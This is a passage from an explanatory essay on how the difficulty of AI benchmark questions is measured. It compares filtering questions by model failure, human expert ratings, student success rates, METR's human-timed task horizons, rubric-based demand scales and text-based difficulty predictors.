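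Random reshuffling doesn't explain so well what happened to the filter models' relatives. For each filter model, Phang and colleagues scored a separately trained model from the same starting point, not the exact model that had done the filtering. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, these relatives dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose. Random reshuffling would also push the strongest models down, since they have no room to rise, but it should lift many models in the lower half.

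Phang and colleagues also looked at two datasets of questions that people had written to defeat a particular model. One was ANLI, and the targeted model scored well below chance on two of its three rounds. Two datasets are too few for a firm conclusion.

These experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, trained separately for each task. Current models are far larger and answer in free text, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for them. It can still occur as long as models from the same family share weaknesses. Phang and colleagues advise against judging a filtered dataset's difficulty by the scores of the model that filtered it.

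### What filtering gains

The main argument for filtering is that easy questions can't separate strong models. Suppose two models score 98% and 97% on 1,000 easy questions. The 1-point gap has a standard error of 0.7 points, so it could well be chance. Under the Rasch model, the same two models would score about 55% and 45% on 1,000 questions hard enough to bring their average down to 50%. The 10-point gap has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

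Deleting the easy questions widens the gap between models' scores without adding information about how they differ. If two models score 80% and 70% on 1,000 questions, and both solve the same 300 easy ones, deleting those changes the scores to 71% and 57%, but the models still differ by 100 correct answers. A benchmark distinguishes models better when the same effort is spent on more informative questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, removed the saturated questions from its knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience and added new ones.

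Filtering can provide the harder questions, and running a model costs much less than asking experts to estimate difficulty. But the calculation with the two models assumes that neither of them, nor any related model, was used to filter the questions. Otherwise, the 10-point gap could come from the selection.

### How long the questions stay hard

OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set of HLE questions in the paper by Phan and colleagues, at 8.0%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

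The two scores aren't strictly comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, and o1 was one of the filter models, so the selection lowered o1's score. But the selection can explain only a small part of the rise, because models that weren't filters also did badly in early 2025. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o3-mini 13.4%. The filter included no DeepSeek models, so DeepSeek-R1's low score is good evidence that most of the questions were hard for models in general at that time, though less than two years later they were no longer hard for the best models.

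Other benchmarks have also become easy for newer models. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag in 2023. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because it was saturated. A label such as "hard" therefore needs a date and a list of models. Without them, a reader can't tell whether few models or nearly all of them can solve the "hard" questions.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced HLE in the index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions instead of 2,500. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 500 of them as reasoning questions and 500 as knowledge questions. The even split gives both kinds equal weight in the average score, so a model can no longer gain or lose because one kind is more common. It also makes scores on the two versions hard to compare.

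The makers don't seem to have selected questions by model failure again when they refined the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond without tools in the company's tests in October. We would expect a much lower score if the makers had kept only questions that the best models of 2026 failed. Artificial Analysis runs each question once. With 1,000 questions, this gives an average accurate to within about 3 points, but one run per question isn't enough to tell which failures would happen again.

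### Easy questions that models still fail

Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to find out how often failures repeat. Its 544 questions include tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team wanted questions that are easy to explain, easy for people to answer, and absurd for a leading model to fail. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture, but not the task.

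The filter was very loose, since it kept an original question if even one of 20 runs across five models produced an error. If every model had a 2% chance of failing each candidate on each run, about a third of the candidates would pass the filter, and they would be no harder than the ones left out.

To separate bad luck from lasting weaknesses, Kelly and colleagues ran 18 newer models six times on every question. From their results we can work out how likely a model that fails once is to fail three more times in a row:

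| Model | Fails a single attempt | Fails four attempts out of four | Chance that one failure leads to three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low reasoning effort | 5.1% | 2.1% | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |

At high reasoning effort, when it writes more before answering, GPT-6.2 Astra fails almost the same few questions every time. At low effort it fails more than twice as many on a single attempt, but it solves most of the extra ones within four attempts. An evaluator who filtered questions with it at low effort would therefore keep many that it can solve. For most of the other models at their highest settings, the chance in the last column is between 55% and 70%, so a single failure is reasonable but far from conclusive evidence of a lasting weakness.

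Small error rates add up when a model has to be right every time. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they got all sixteen answers in a family right (four attempts at each of four questions) only 86% of the time. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each attempt would do so 85% of the time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

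When one of the twelve best models failed a question, it usually solved the other three questions in that family in all six runs. A model that miscounts the objects in one picture can still count correctly in every run on three similar pictures, so its failure is weak evidence that it can't count.

Different models often failed the same variant, though. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three had 11 wrong answers between them. That question is hard for models in general for some reason other than the skill the family was meant to test. Kelly and colleagues had checked it for ambiguity by hand, but a subtle defect could still explain the pattern.

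These error rates don't apply to everyday questions, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, because the variants also had to make at least one model fail. The choice of filter models may have affected the ranking too. By the time the variants were finished, the panel had grown to seven models: three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The questions should therefore reflect the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models more than those of OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took three of the top four places, which could be because the filtering was biased against the other two companies' models or because OpenAI's models are more reliable. Scores on similar questions that no model had filtered would help separate the two explanations.

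### Safer ways to filter

Using several filter models spreads the disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Suppose B, like A, has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the benchmark and a 10% chance in the other, but its stronger half is unrelated to A's. If an evaluator keeps only the questions that both models fail in a single run, about 250 remain. When run again on these, A and B score 18% each, while a third model, C, whose strengths are unrelated to theirs, scores 50%. The evaluator can fairly compare A with B on these questions, but not either of them with C.

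C's score also helps show whether the kept questions are hard for models other than A and B. If C does much worse on them than on a random sample of the candidates, some of what makes them hard for A and B also makes them hard for C. The evaluator needs to set aside that sample before filtering, and C should come from a different developer from A and B.

The rule for combining the filters also matters. Humanity's First Exam kept a question if any filter model failed it, so one model's weakness was enough. HLE required all of the models, or all but one, to fail, which favors questions that are hard for many models. Defective questions easily pass a strict rule, so people need to check the questions more carefully. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 HLE physics questions. Humanity's First Exam used a loose rule but still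 lost 115 of 251 families in an audit for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems and variants that changed the task.

Repeated runs let the evaluator select questions by estimated failure rate instead of by one unlucky answer. The final scores must then come from fresh runs. In the first example, A answered every kept question wrong during filtering, so reusing those answers would give A a score of 0% instead of 18%. Including them in the response matrix would also distort the difficulty estimates, because it would record a failure by A on every question, including the 50 or so that A usually solves.

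## Can human performance supply an independent measure of difficulty?

An evaluator can estimate difficulty separately from model competency by using human performance to set the difficulty of every question before any language model answers it. Suppose skilled people need about five minutes for each task in one group and about five hours for each task in another. A model might do worse on the long tasks, equally well on both, or better on the long ones, and the evaluator would learn something about the model from any of these results. When difficulty is defined by the models' own failures, models do worse on hard questions almost by definition. The human measurements also stay the same when a new model is added to the evaluation.

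When difficulty is measured by human performance, models can do either better or worse on harder tasks. In Humanity's First Exam, models tended to do better on the kinds of task that people found harder, which could not have happened if difficulty had been computed from the models' own failures.

Human measures of difficulty are independent of the models, but they depend on which people take the test. A question's success rate among students still defines difficulty by failure, with students in place of models. The choice of questions can also reintroduce a dependence on models. If benchmark makers keep only the questions that models fail, the relation between human difficulty and model success will be distorted, however carefully they measure human performance.

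### Asking experts

The easiest human measure to collect is people's judgment of how difficult a question is. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* describes several sets of labels for ARC, a dataset of science exam questions. Experts rated each question as easy, medium or hard. Other labels record the school grade the question was written for and the kind of thinking it requires, from remembering a fact to evaluating a claim.

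Using only three levels loses little precision. Three equally large classes in perfect order would still have a rank correlation of 0.94 with a much finer ranking. A bigger problem is that ratings reflect how hard a question looks to the rater. Experts may forget what it was like not to know the answer, and they may picture different students. A school grade mainly indicates when teachers cover a topic, so a tricky question for ten-year-olds can be harder than a simple definition for fourteen-year-olds. The human judgments with which EIP had 90% agreement were also opinions about how hard questions looked.

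### Counting how many people succeed

Exam boards often try out questions on students before using them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students. If half the students solve a question, the success rate has a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points. If half of the study's 21 language models solved it, the standard error would be about 11 points.

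These success rates apply to people who chose to study medicine and prepared for the exam. Most other people would fail nearly all the questions, and the order of difficulty might be different for them. Time limits and lucky guesses also affect the rates. Questions that none of the test-takers solve can't be ranked against each other.

New questions have no such record, and testing them on hundreds of students is slow and expensive. Easy2Hard-Bench, a 2024 collection by Ding and colleagues, was an early attempt to give benchmarks fine-grained difficulty scores. It used students' results to score its competition mathematics problems (the E2H-AMC set). *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports that, for datasets on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the researchers fitted an IRT model to language models' answers and searched for the subset of models whose difficulty rankings best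 matched human judgments. Any agreement between those scores and the same judgments is therefore partly a result of how the models were selected.

Another shortcut is to have language models imitate students. Li and colleagues told models to answer as students of low, average or high ability, but accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 scored 92.4% on the SAT mathematics questions normally and 91.4% when told to answer as a low-ability student. A pool of such imitations would fail on the same questions as an ordinary pool of models.

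### Timing skilled people

METR, a research non-profit, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. The 170 tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours. Recognizing which of four files is a shell script took about three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours.

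The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If two successful attempts take one hour and four hours, the human time is two hours.

The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

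Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which its chance of success is 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.86 would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

This has the same form as the Rasch model, with the logarithm of the horizon as competency and the logarithm of human time as difficulty, except that the steepness can differ between models. But the analyst already knows the difficulties and only has to estimate $h$ and $\beta$ from the model's answers.

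The drop in model success on tasks that take humans longer is therefore an empirical finding. Kwa and colleagues report that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

The horizon is measured in human time, but human time has little effect on how the models rank. If all the curves were equally steep and every model attempted the same tasks equally often, the horizons would rank the models by their number of successes, as a Rasch leaderboard does. METR's formula lets the steepness vary, so the order can differ somewhat. The human times mainly make the gaps between models easier to interpret. A reader can infer roughly which tasks a model can do from a horizon of two hours, but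 learns little from an accuracy of 60% alone.

### Errors in the human times

Kwa and colleagues used 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, of which only 286 succeeded. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two engineers finish a task in one and four hours while three others give up after eight, the recorded time is still two hours, the geometric mean of the two successes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

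Some tasks have no usable human measurements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of METR's later set of 228 tasks, reports that 29% of the human times are experts' estimates. For those tasks, the measure of difficulty is again expert opinion, expressed in hours.

The choice of people matters at least as much. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's software and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A task that takes a maintainer 20 minutes might take a contractor four hours, so anyone reporting a time horizon has to describe the people who were timed, just as anyone reporting a failure rate has to say which models were tested.

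Trends are more reliable than individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated the human times. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. He couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look too short compared with the rest, and the trend would change too.

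Researchers can get human solving times from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems for programmers, without hiring anyone, but these times are rougher. The site records how long after a problem's publication each user solves it, so someone who was asleep when the problem appeared looks slow. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, therefore used only the five fastest solvers of each of 50 problems. This excludes most late starters, but the remaining times come from exceptional people. The best models in their April 2026 data had horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours on this scale, and these horizons would have been longer if ordinary solvers had set the times.

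### Is an hour always worth the same?

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI models rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR's curve assumes. They fitted a version of the Rasch model to the answers of 26 AI models, allowing average task difficulty to follow any smooth, rising curve of human time. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

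This check uses the models' answers to estimate difficulty, but it isn't circular in the way EIP is. The human times came first, and they could have turned out to be useless for predicting the models' success. Nguyen and Fithian cite two other studies that found little relation between human time and AI success, one by METR on understanding videos and another on a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

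They also compared METR's horizons with the competencies from their own model. After a simple rescaling, the competencies matched the logarithms of the horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996). This is reassuring for anyone who has a response matrix but no human times, but it is weak evidence that either number measures competency correctly, because both depend mostly on the same successes and failures.

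### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* calls even the expanded set "nearly saturated". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. With so few tasks, small details affect the estimates. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

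Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models design new evaluations and METR's researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

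For such tasks, people have to judge the answer as well as provide the measure of difficulty. Human time may also be a poor measure for them, because it captures only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources, than on tidy tasks that take people equally long. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI likewise reported that its models do worse on real work from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

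### Scoring what a task demands

Rubrics are meant to measure difficulty without timing or testing anyone. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced a set of them along with ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), a collection of labelled questions. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the collection contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Each question has a level on 18 scales of cognitive and knowledge demands. Level 0 means the question makes almost no demand of that kind, and level 5+ means it demands more than the rubric's highest example.

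A level describes what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly, so it shouldn't depend on who attempts the question. An evaluator can plot a model's success rate against the levels of one scale, as METR does with time, and see where the model starts to fail. Separate scales also help explain a failure, because a question that needs a rare fact and one that needs a long chain of reasoning can have the same failure rate but very different profiles.

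The collection needs 289,944 labels. At one minute per label, a person would need more than 4,800 hours, so language models apply the rubrics. The annotating model reads only the question and the rubric, not the response matrix, so this doesn't restore the original circularity. But the annotating model's own weaknesses can still influence the labels. If it tends to give high levels to questions that confuse both it and the models being scored, the labels will predict those models' failures without correctly describing what the questions demand. It may also overlook a trap and rate the question as undemanding, so other models that fall into the trap seem to fail an easy question.

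Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the size of this problem. They showed each model a question with its correct answer, asked how difficult it was, and separately tested whether the model could solve it. When they compared a question the model failed with one it solved, the model had rated the failed one as harder only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings. The ratings therefore contained little information about the models' own failures. The figure was 67% for GPT-5, however, so the problem may be larger for stronger models. The models also gave only overall impressions of difficulty, and ratings based on detailed rubrics may behave differently.

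A direct test would take questions that human raters put at the same level and check whether the annotating model gives higher levels to the ones it answers wrongly. If it does, its failures are affecting its labels. Using an annotator from a different developer would help, though models from different companies can share misconceptions.

Combining the scales can also reintroduce the response matrix. To turn 18 levels into one prediction of success, an analyst usually has to learn from models' answers how much each scale matters. Using those answers is harmless if the predictions hold for models and questions that the analyst didn't use.

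### How closely do people and models agree?

Li and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to their 21 models' answers and compared the resulting difficulties with those for real students:

| Exam | Rank correlation with student difficulty | Questions that at least 90% of models solved | Same, among the third hardest for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.134 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.309 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
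| SAT reading and writing | 0.304 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.386 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

They attribute the weak agreement to models finding many of the questions too easy. On three quarters of the medical exam questions, at most two of the 21 models failed, so a slip by a single model can move a question a long way up the ranking. But the shortage of failures can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation would still be about 0.75 if all those easy questions were tied and the rest were in the students' order. The last column is evidence of a real difference between students and models. In the medical exam, 70% of the questions that students found hardest were solved by nearly all the models, close to the figure of about 78% for the other questions. In SAT mathematics the gap was much wider, roughly 32% against 66%.

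Li and colleagues also say that models' ratings of difficulty match student difficulty better than difficulty computed from the models' failures does, which is true of the better models but not of the average. GPT-4.1's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with student difficulty across the four exams, but the average for all 21 models' ratings was 0.28, the same as for the Rasch difficulties computed from their failures.

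*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* used far more models. It fitted the Rasch model separately to six benchmarks, using 4,354 to 5,870 models for each, so random error in the difficulties should be small. The difficulties still correlated only weakly with expert ratings and school grades. The correlations were slightly positive on ARC and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro. The study concludes that difficulty for models differs from difficulty for people, but it relied on these labels and didn't compare how many people solved each question or how long they took. The correlations could also be weak because the labels describe human difficulty badly.

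Human and model difficulty agree much better on METR's tasks, probably because the tasks cover a far wider range. They take people from one second to thirty hours, a factor of over 100,000, while most questions in a single exam are of broadly similar difficulty. If human and model difficulty had a correlation of 0.9 over a wide range, the correlation would fall to about 0.38 among questions with a fifth of that spread in human difficulty and the same amount of scatter. This may partly explain the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's data. A human measure can therefore distinguish tasks that take minutes from tasks that take days, yet still rank the questions within one exam poorly.

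Holmes and Schmitt compared the time people needed to solve problems with the number of tokens a model writes per correct answer, including its failed attempts. For GPT-5.4, a problem that took people ten times as long needed about 4.4 times as many tokens, and human time explained 54% of the variation in token use on a logarithmic scale. The comparison covers only problems that the model solved at least half the time.

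### What models' activations reveal

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict either how hard students found a question or how often the model itself would succeed. Each probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question, before it writes an answer. On E2H-AMC, predictions of student difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the real values, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for predictions of the model's own success rate.

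Vocabulary and noisy labels could explain why student difficulty was easier to predict than the models' own success rates, and these explanations are simpler than the models understanding students better than themselves. A predictor that used only the words in the question reached 0.72 to 0.74 for student difficulty, so much of that information is in the vocabulary. The student scores also come from many test-takers, while the largest model's success rates came from five attempts per question. Five attempts allow only six possible scores, and a strong model gets the top score on many questions, so its labels are noisy and often tied, which makes them harder to predict.

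The correlation between student difficulty and the model difficulty predicted by the probe was also weaker when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI open-weight model, it fell from about 0.65 at the low reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the high setting. Extra reasoning let the model solve problems that students find hard, so its remaining failures were less related to student difficulty.

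The gap between people and models on a test can be large and can shrink quickly, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Measured by model failure, environments that people could already solve went from almost impossible to fairly easy in eight months.

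### Two explanations for the disagreement

One explanation is that human measures are wrong for models. Medical exams are hard for students largely because there is so much to memorize, and a model that has read the textbooks doesn't have that problem. Counting objects, as in Humanity's First Exam, is easy for people but hard for models. On this view, evaluators who want to predict model failures should study models. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probes predicted a model's failures better than student difficulty did, at every reasoning setting. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* also found that Qwen3 models, which had no part in the Rasch fits, did worse on each harder group of questions.

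The other explanation is that failure-based scores partly measure something besides difficulty, such as wrong answer keys, faulty grading, or the shared gaps of a few model families. Even if human results measured difficulty perfectly, they wouldn't match such scores. The Qwen3 test can't rule this out, because new models will also fail a question whose key is wrong.

Random error is the easiest possibility to check, using the agreement between the two halves of Bao and colleagues' pool of eight models. By a standard formula for combining two halves of a test, the full pool's difficulties could correlate with perfectly measured human difficulty at up to about 0.96 on E2H-AMC and 0.83 on HARP. The actual correlations with the human labels were only 0.535 and 0.354. Noise from using only eight models therefore explains little of the disagreement between model and human difficulty, though noise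 in the human labels may explain more.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations by having experts solve the questions that are easy for people and hard for models, without seeing the answer key. If most of these questions are defective, the failure-based scores are at fault, but if most are sound, what is hard for models really does differ from what is hard for people. Questions that are hard for people and easy for models need a different check, because the answers may have been in the models' training data. Testing models on new versions with different numbers or facts would show whether they can still solve them.

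The evaluator could then remove the defective questions and try to predict new models' failures from human difficulty alone, failure-based difficulty alone, and both together. If adding human difficulty to the failure-based score improves the predictions, human difficulty contains information that the old models' failures did not provide. Otherwise, there is little reason to collect human data when the only aim is to predict what models will fail.

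Even then, human attempts would be useful for finding defective questions. METR gives people and models the same instructions and scores them with the same program, so a person's success shows that the task is possible and that the program accepts at least one solution. Similarly, people had solved every ARC-AGI-3 environment, so impossible tasks couldn't explain the models' scores below 1% in March.

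## Can difficulty be read from the question itself?

A program that generates puzzles can set their difficulty before anyone attempts them. For example, it might put some birds in a row on a branch, give clues such as "the owl is to the left of the crow", and ask which bird is third from the left. The number of birds is then a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's results. The program also sets the order of the birds, so the answer key should be right, and it can generate as many new puzzles as an evaluator needs.

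### Puzzles with an adjustable size

Larger puzzles should be harder because they give a model more chances to make an error. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step spoils the answer, its chance of solving a puzzle with $n$ steps is $p^n$. A model that gets 95% of steps right solves 77% of five-step puzzles, 60% of ten-step puzzles and 36% of twenty-step puzzles. A weaker model solves fewer at every length, but the order of difficulty is the same, so the evaluator can rank the puzzles without a response matrix.

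This only works for puzzles of the same kind. Suppose two invented models add up lists of numbers and count objects in pictures:

| | Right on each addition | Right on each object | Solves a sum with 20 additions | Counts 5 objects correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99.5% | 80% | 90% | 33% |
| Model B | 95% | 99% | 36% | 95% |

The picture is harder for A and the sum is harder for B. The sum has four times as many steps, but that doesn't settle which is harder, because a step of addition and a step of counting aren't equally difficult. To put both on one scale, the evaluator needs to know how many counting steps are as difficult as one addition step, and that ratio has to come from the results of some pool of models or people. In the earlier example of sorting and subset sum, a real model needed more tokens for the problem that is easier in theory.

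Even within one kind of puzzle, the number of objects doesn't fully determine difficulty. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, published in October 2026, includes Rasch difficulties for ordering puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. Compared with the rest of the test questions, puzzles with three birds were 0.84 units easier and puzzles with five birds were 1.15 units harder, but puzzles with seven golfers were only 0.39 units harder. There were about six five-bird puzzles and 18 seven-golfer puzzles, so some of this may be chance. In some puzzles, one of the clues is also the answer. For instance, a clue states that the plums are the cheapest fruit, and the question is which fruit is cheapest. Questions of this sort were 1.28 units easier than the rest. The number of clues a solver has to combine would be a better parameter than the number of objects.

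Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model, from 1973, estimates the exchange rates openly. It treats difficulty as a weighted sum of features, such as how often a question requires each mental operation:

$$\text{difficulty}(q) = w_1 x_1(q) + w_2 x_2(q) + \dots$$

The counts $x$ come from the question and the weights $w$ from test-takers' answers. This greatly reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. The main EIP study had to estimate 35,550 separate difficulties from the response matrix, whereas this method would estimate only a few weights, and one lucky guess or wrong answer key can hardly change a weight. But an expert has to list the right features.

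### Predicting difficulty from the wording

In their September 2026 audit of MMLU, Paquin and Jain tried to predict the difficulty of its 14,042 questions from nine features of the text. They had estimated the difficulties from the answers of 1,000 models. The features included the longest chain of reasoning operations in the question, the depth of its grammar, the rarity of its words, its share of names and its use of negation.

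The nine features together explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Word count alone explained 0.6%. Random error in the difficulty estimates can't account for the low figure, since estimates from random halves of the models agreed almost perfectly.

A text encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers that reflect its meaning, did better. A simple formula fitted to the encoder's output for each question and its answer options explained 12.7% of the variation in difficulty when cross-validated, meaning tested on questions that weren't used to fit it. Paquin and Jain treat this as a ceiling and conclude that most of the difficulty is "not recoverable from item text, by any method".

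That conclusion is too strong for a test of one small encoder, and the 12.7% is better read as a minimum. A question's subject, one of 57, explained 13.5% on its own, and the encoder and subject together explained 16.0%. A reader can usually tell the subject from the question, so the encoder must have missed information that was in the text. In the October study, two encoders used in this way explained 19% and 20% of the variation in difficulty on GSM8K, while a language model trained further for the task explained 36%.

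There is probably a limit to how well a question's text can predict its difficulty, though. Whether models can correctly answer a question about an obscure fact depends on how often the fact appeared in their training data, which the question doesn't show. This may be why text predicts difficulty much better for logic puzzles, where the October study's best predictor explained 65% of the variation.

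The answer options were more informative about difficulty than the question's structure was. Eight features of the options explained 6.8% of the variation in difficulty. A question tended to be harder if a wrong option closely resembled the right one, and easier if the right option resembled the question more than the wrong options did.

The relationship between a question's features and its difficulty also varied by field. In science and mathematics, questions with a higher share of names tended to be harder, while in other subjects the share of names made no difference. Of the nine features, this was the only one whose effect clearly differed between the two groups under the strictest test. A formula fitted to all of MMLU averages over such differences.

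### Why predictors copy the faults of the scores

A predictor learns to match the difficulty scores it is given, including their errors. Another team rechecked 5,984 of the MMLU questions and found faults in 374. Paquin and Jain report that the faulty questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others. If difficulty varies as much in this sample as in the whole benchmark, whether a question was faulty would by itself explain about 4.5% of the variation, more than all nine features of the wording together.

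Faults unrelated to a question's wording do little harm, because a predictor can't learn them. Its predictions average them out and may be more accurate than the original scores. But faults often follow a pattern. In the rechecked sample, 4.7% of science and mathematics questions were faulty, compared with 7.0% of the others. If long questions about legal cases often have disputed answer keys, the predictor will learn that such questions are hard. It will also learn the weaknesses of the Llama models that made up almost a third of the pool.

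Testing the predictor on new questions doesn't expose this, since their difficulty scores have the same faults. A predictor that has learned where the answer keys tend to be wrong will even do better on such a test than one that predicts only how hard the questions really are.

The same applies to predictors that use a model's internal activations. In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to estimate from them how good a model's answer is likely to be, before the model starts writing it. To test the network, they called a question easy if the model answered it correctly three times out of three, and hard otherwise. Given one easy and one hard question from MMBench, a set of questions about images, the network told them apart about 94% of the time. Asking the model itself to rate the difficulty gave 52%, close to chance. But the network was trained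 on the model's answers, marked against the key, so it is still a failure-based measure, even though it needs no answer to a new question.

### Explanations instead of scores

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* aims to produce reasons that people can read and test. The researchers began with the recorded answers of 5,000 models to GSM8K and to WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. They also had answers from 3,811 models to six sets of logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. They fitted the Rasch model to each dataset and divided the questions into three parts.

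They used the first part to generate explanations. They gave the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro either 20 hard and 20 easy questions or five pairs of one hard and one easy question, along with the reference answers and difficulties. It generated possible reasons for the difference in difficulty, such as "requires at least five distinct arithmetic operations". Running 60 rounds per dataset and removing near-duplicates left between 127 and 233 explanations for each dataset. They then used a second model to label which explanations applied to which questions.

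The researchers used the second part to select explanations. They fitted a formula to 100 random subsets of these questions, using a method that drops explanations that add little, and kept the explanations that survived most often. The third part was for the final test. The strongest explanations for GSM8K included these:

| Explanation | Share of test questions | Extra difficulty |
|---|---|---|
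| The reference answer contains an error | 1% | 3.70 |
| The solver must work out a rate or percentage, not just apply one | 9% | 2.04 |
| Results of earlier steps feed into later ones | 51% | 1.50 |
| The solver must set up an equation | 4% | 1.43 |

Under the Rasch model, a gap of 3.70 means that a model with a 50% chance on an ordinary question has about a 2% chance on one with a faulty reference answer. No other explanation that applied to more than one test question had as large an effect. The estimate of 3.70 is based on only two of the 200 test questions, so its exact size is unreliable, but the 374 faulty MMLU questions show an effect in the same direction.

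The method could find this cause because the language model saw the reference answers. A written explanation is also more useful here than a score, because an evaluator who reads "the reference answer contains an error" knows to repair the question instead of giving it extra weight.

Together, the selected explanations predicted 37% of the variation in difficulty on GSM8K and 58% on the logic puzzles, but only 9% on WinoGrande. People shown pairs of WinoGrande questions agreed with the models' order of difficulty 73.4% of the time, so the text must contain clues that the explanations missed.

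### Editing a question and measuring again

These are all correlations. Questions with many steps also tend to be longer and may have more errors in their answer keys, so the number of steps could predict failure without causing it. The researchers therefore edited questions to add or remove one property at a time, which is close to the experiment suggested earlier for testing whether a property causes failure.

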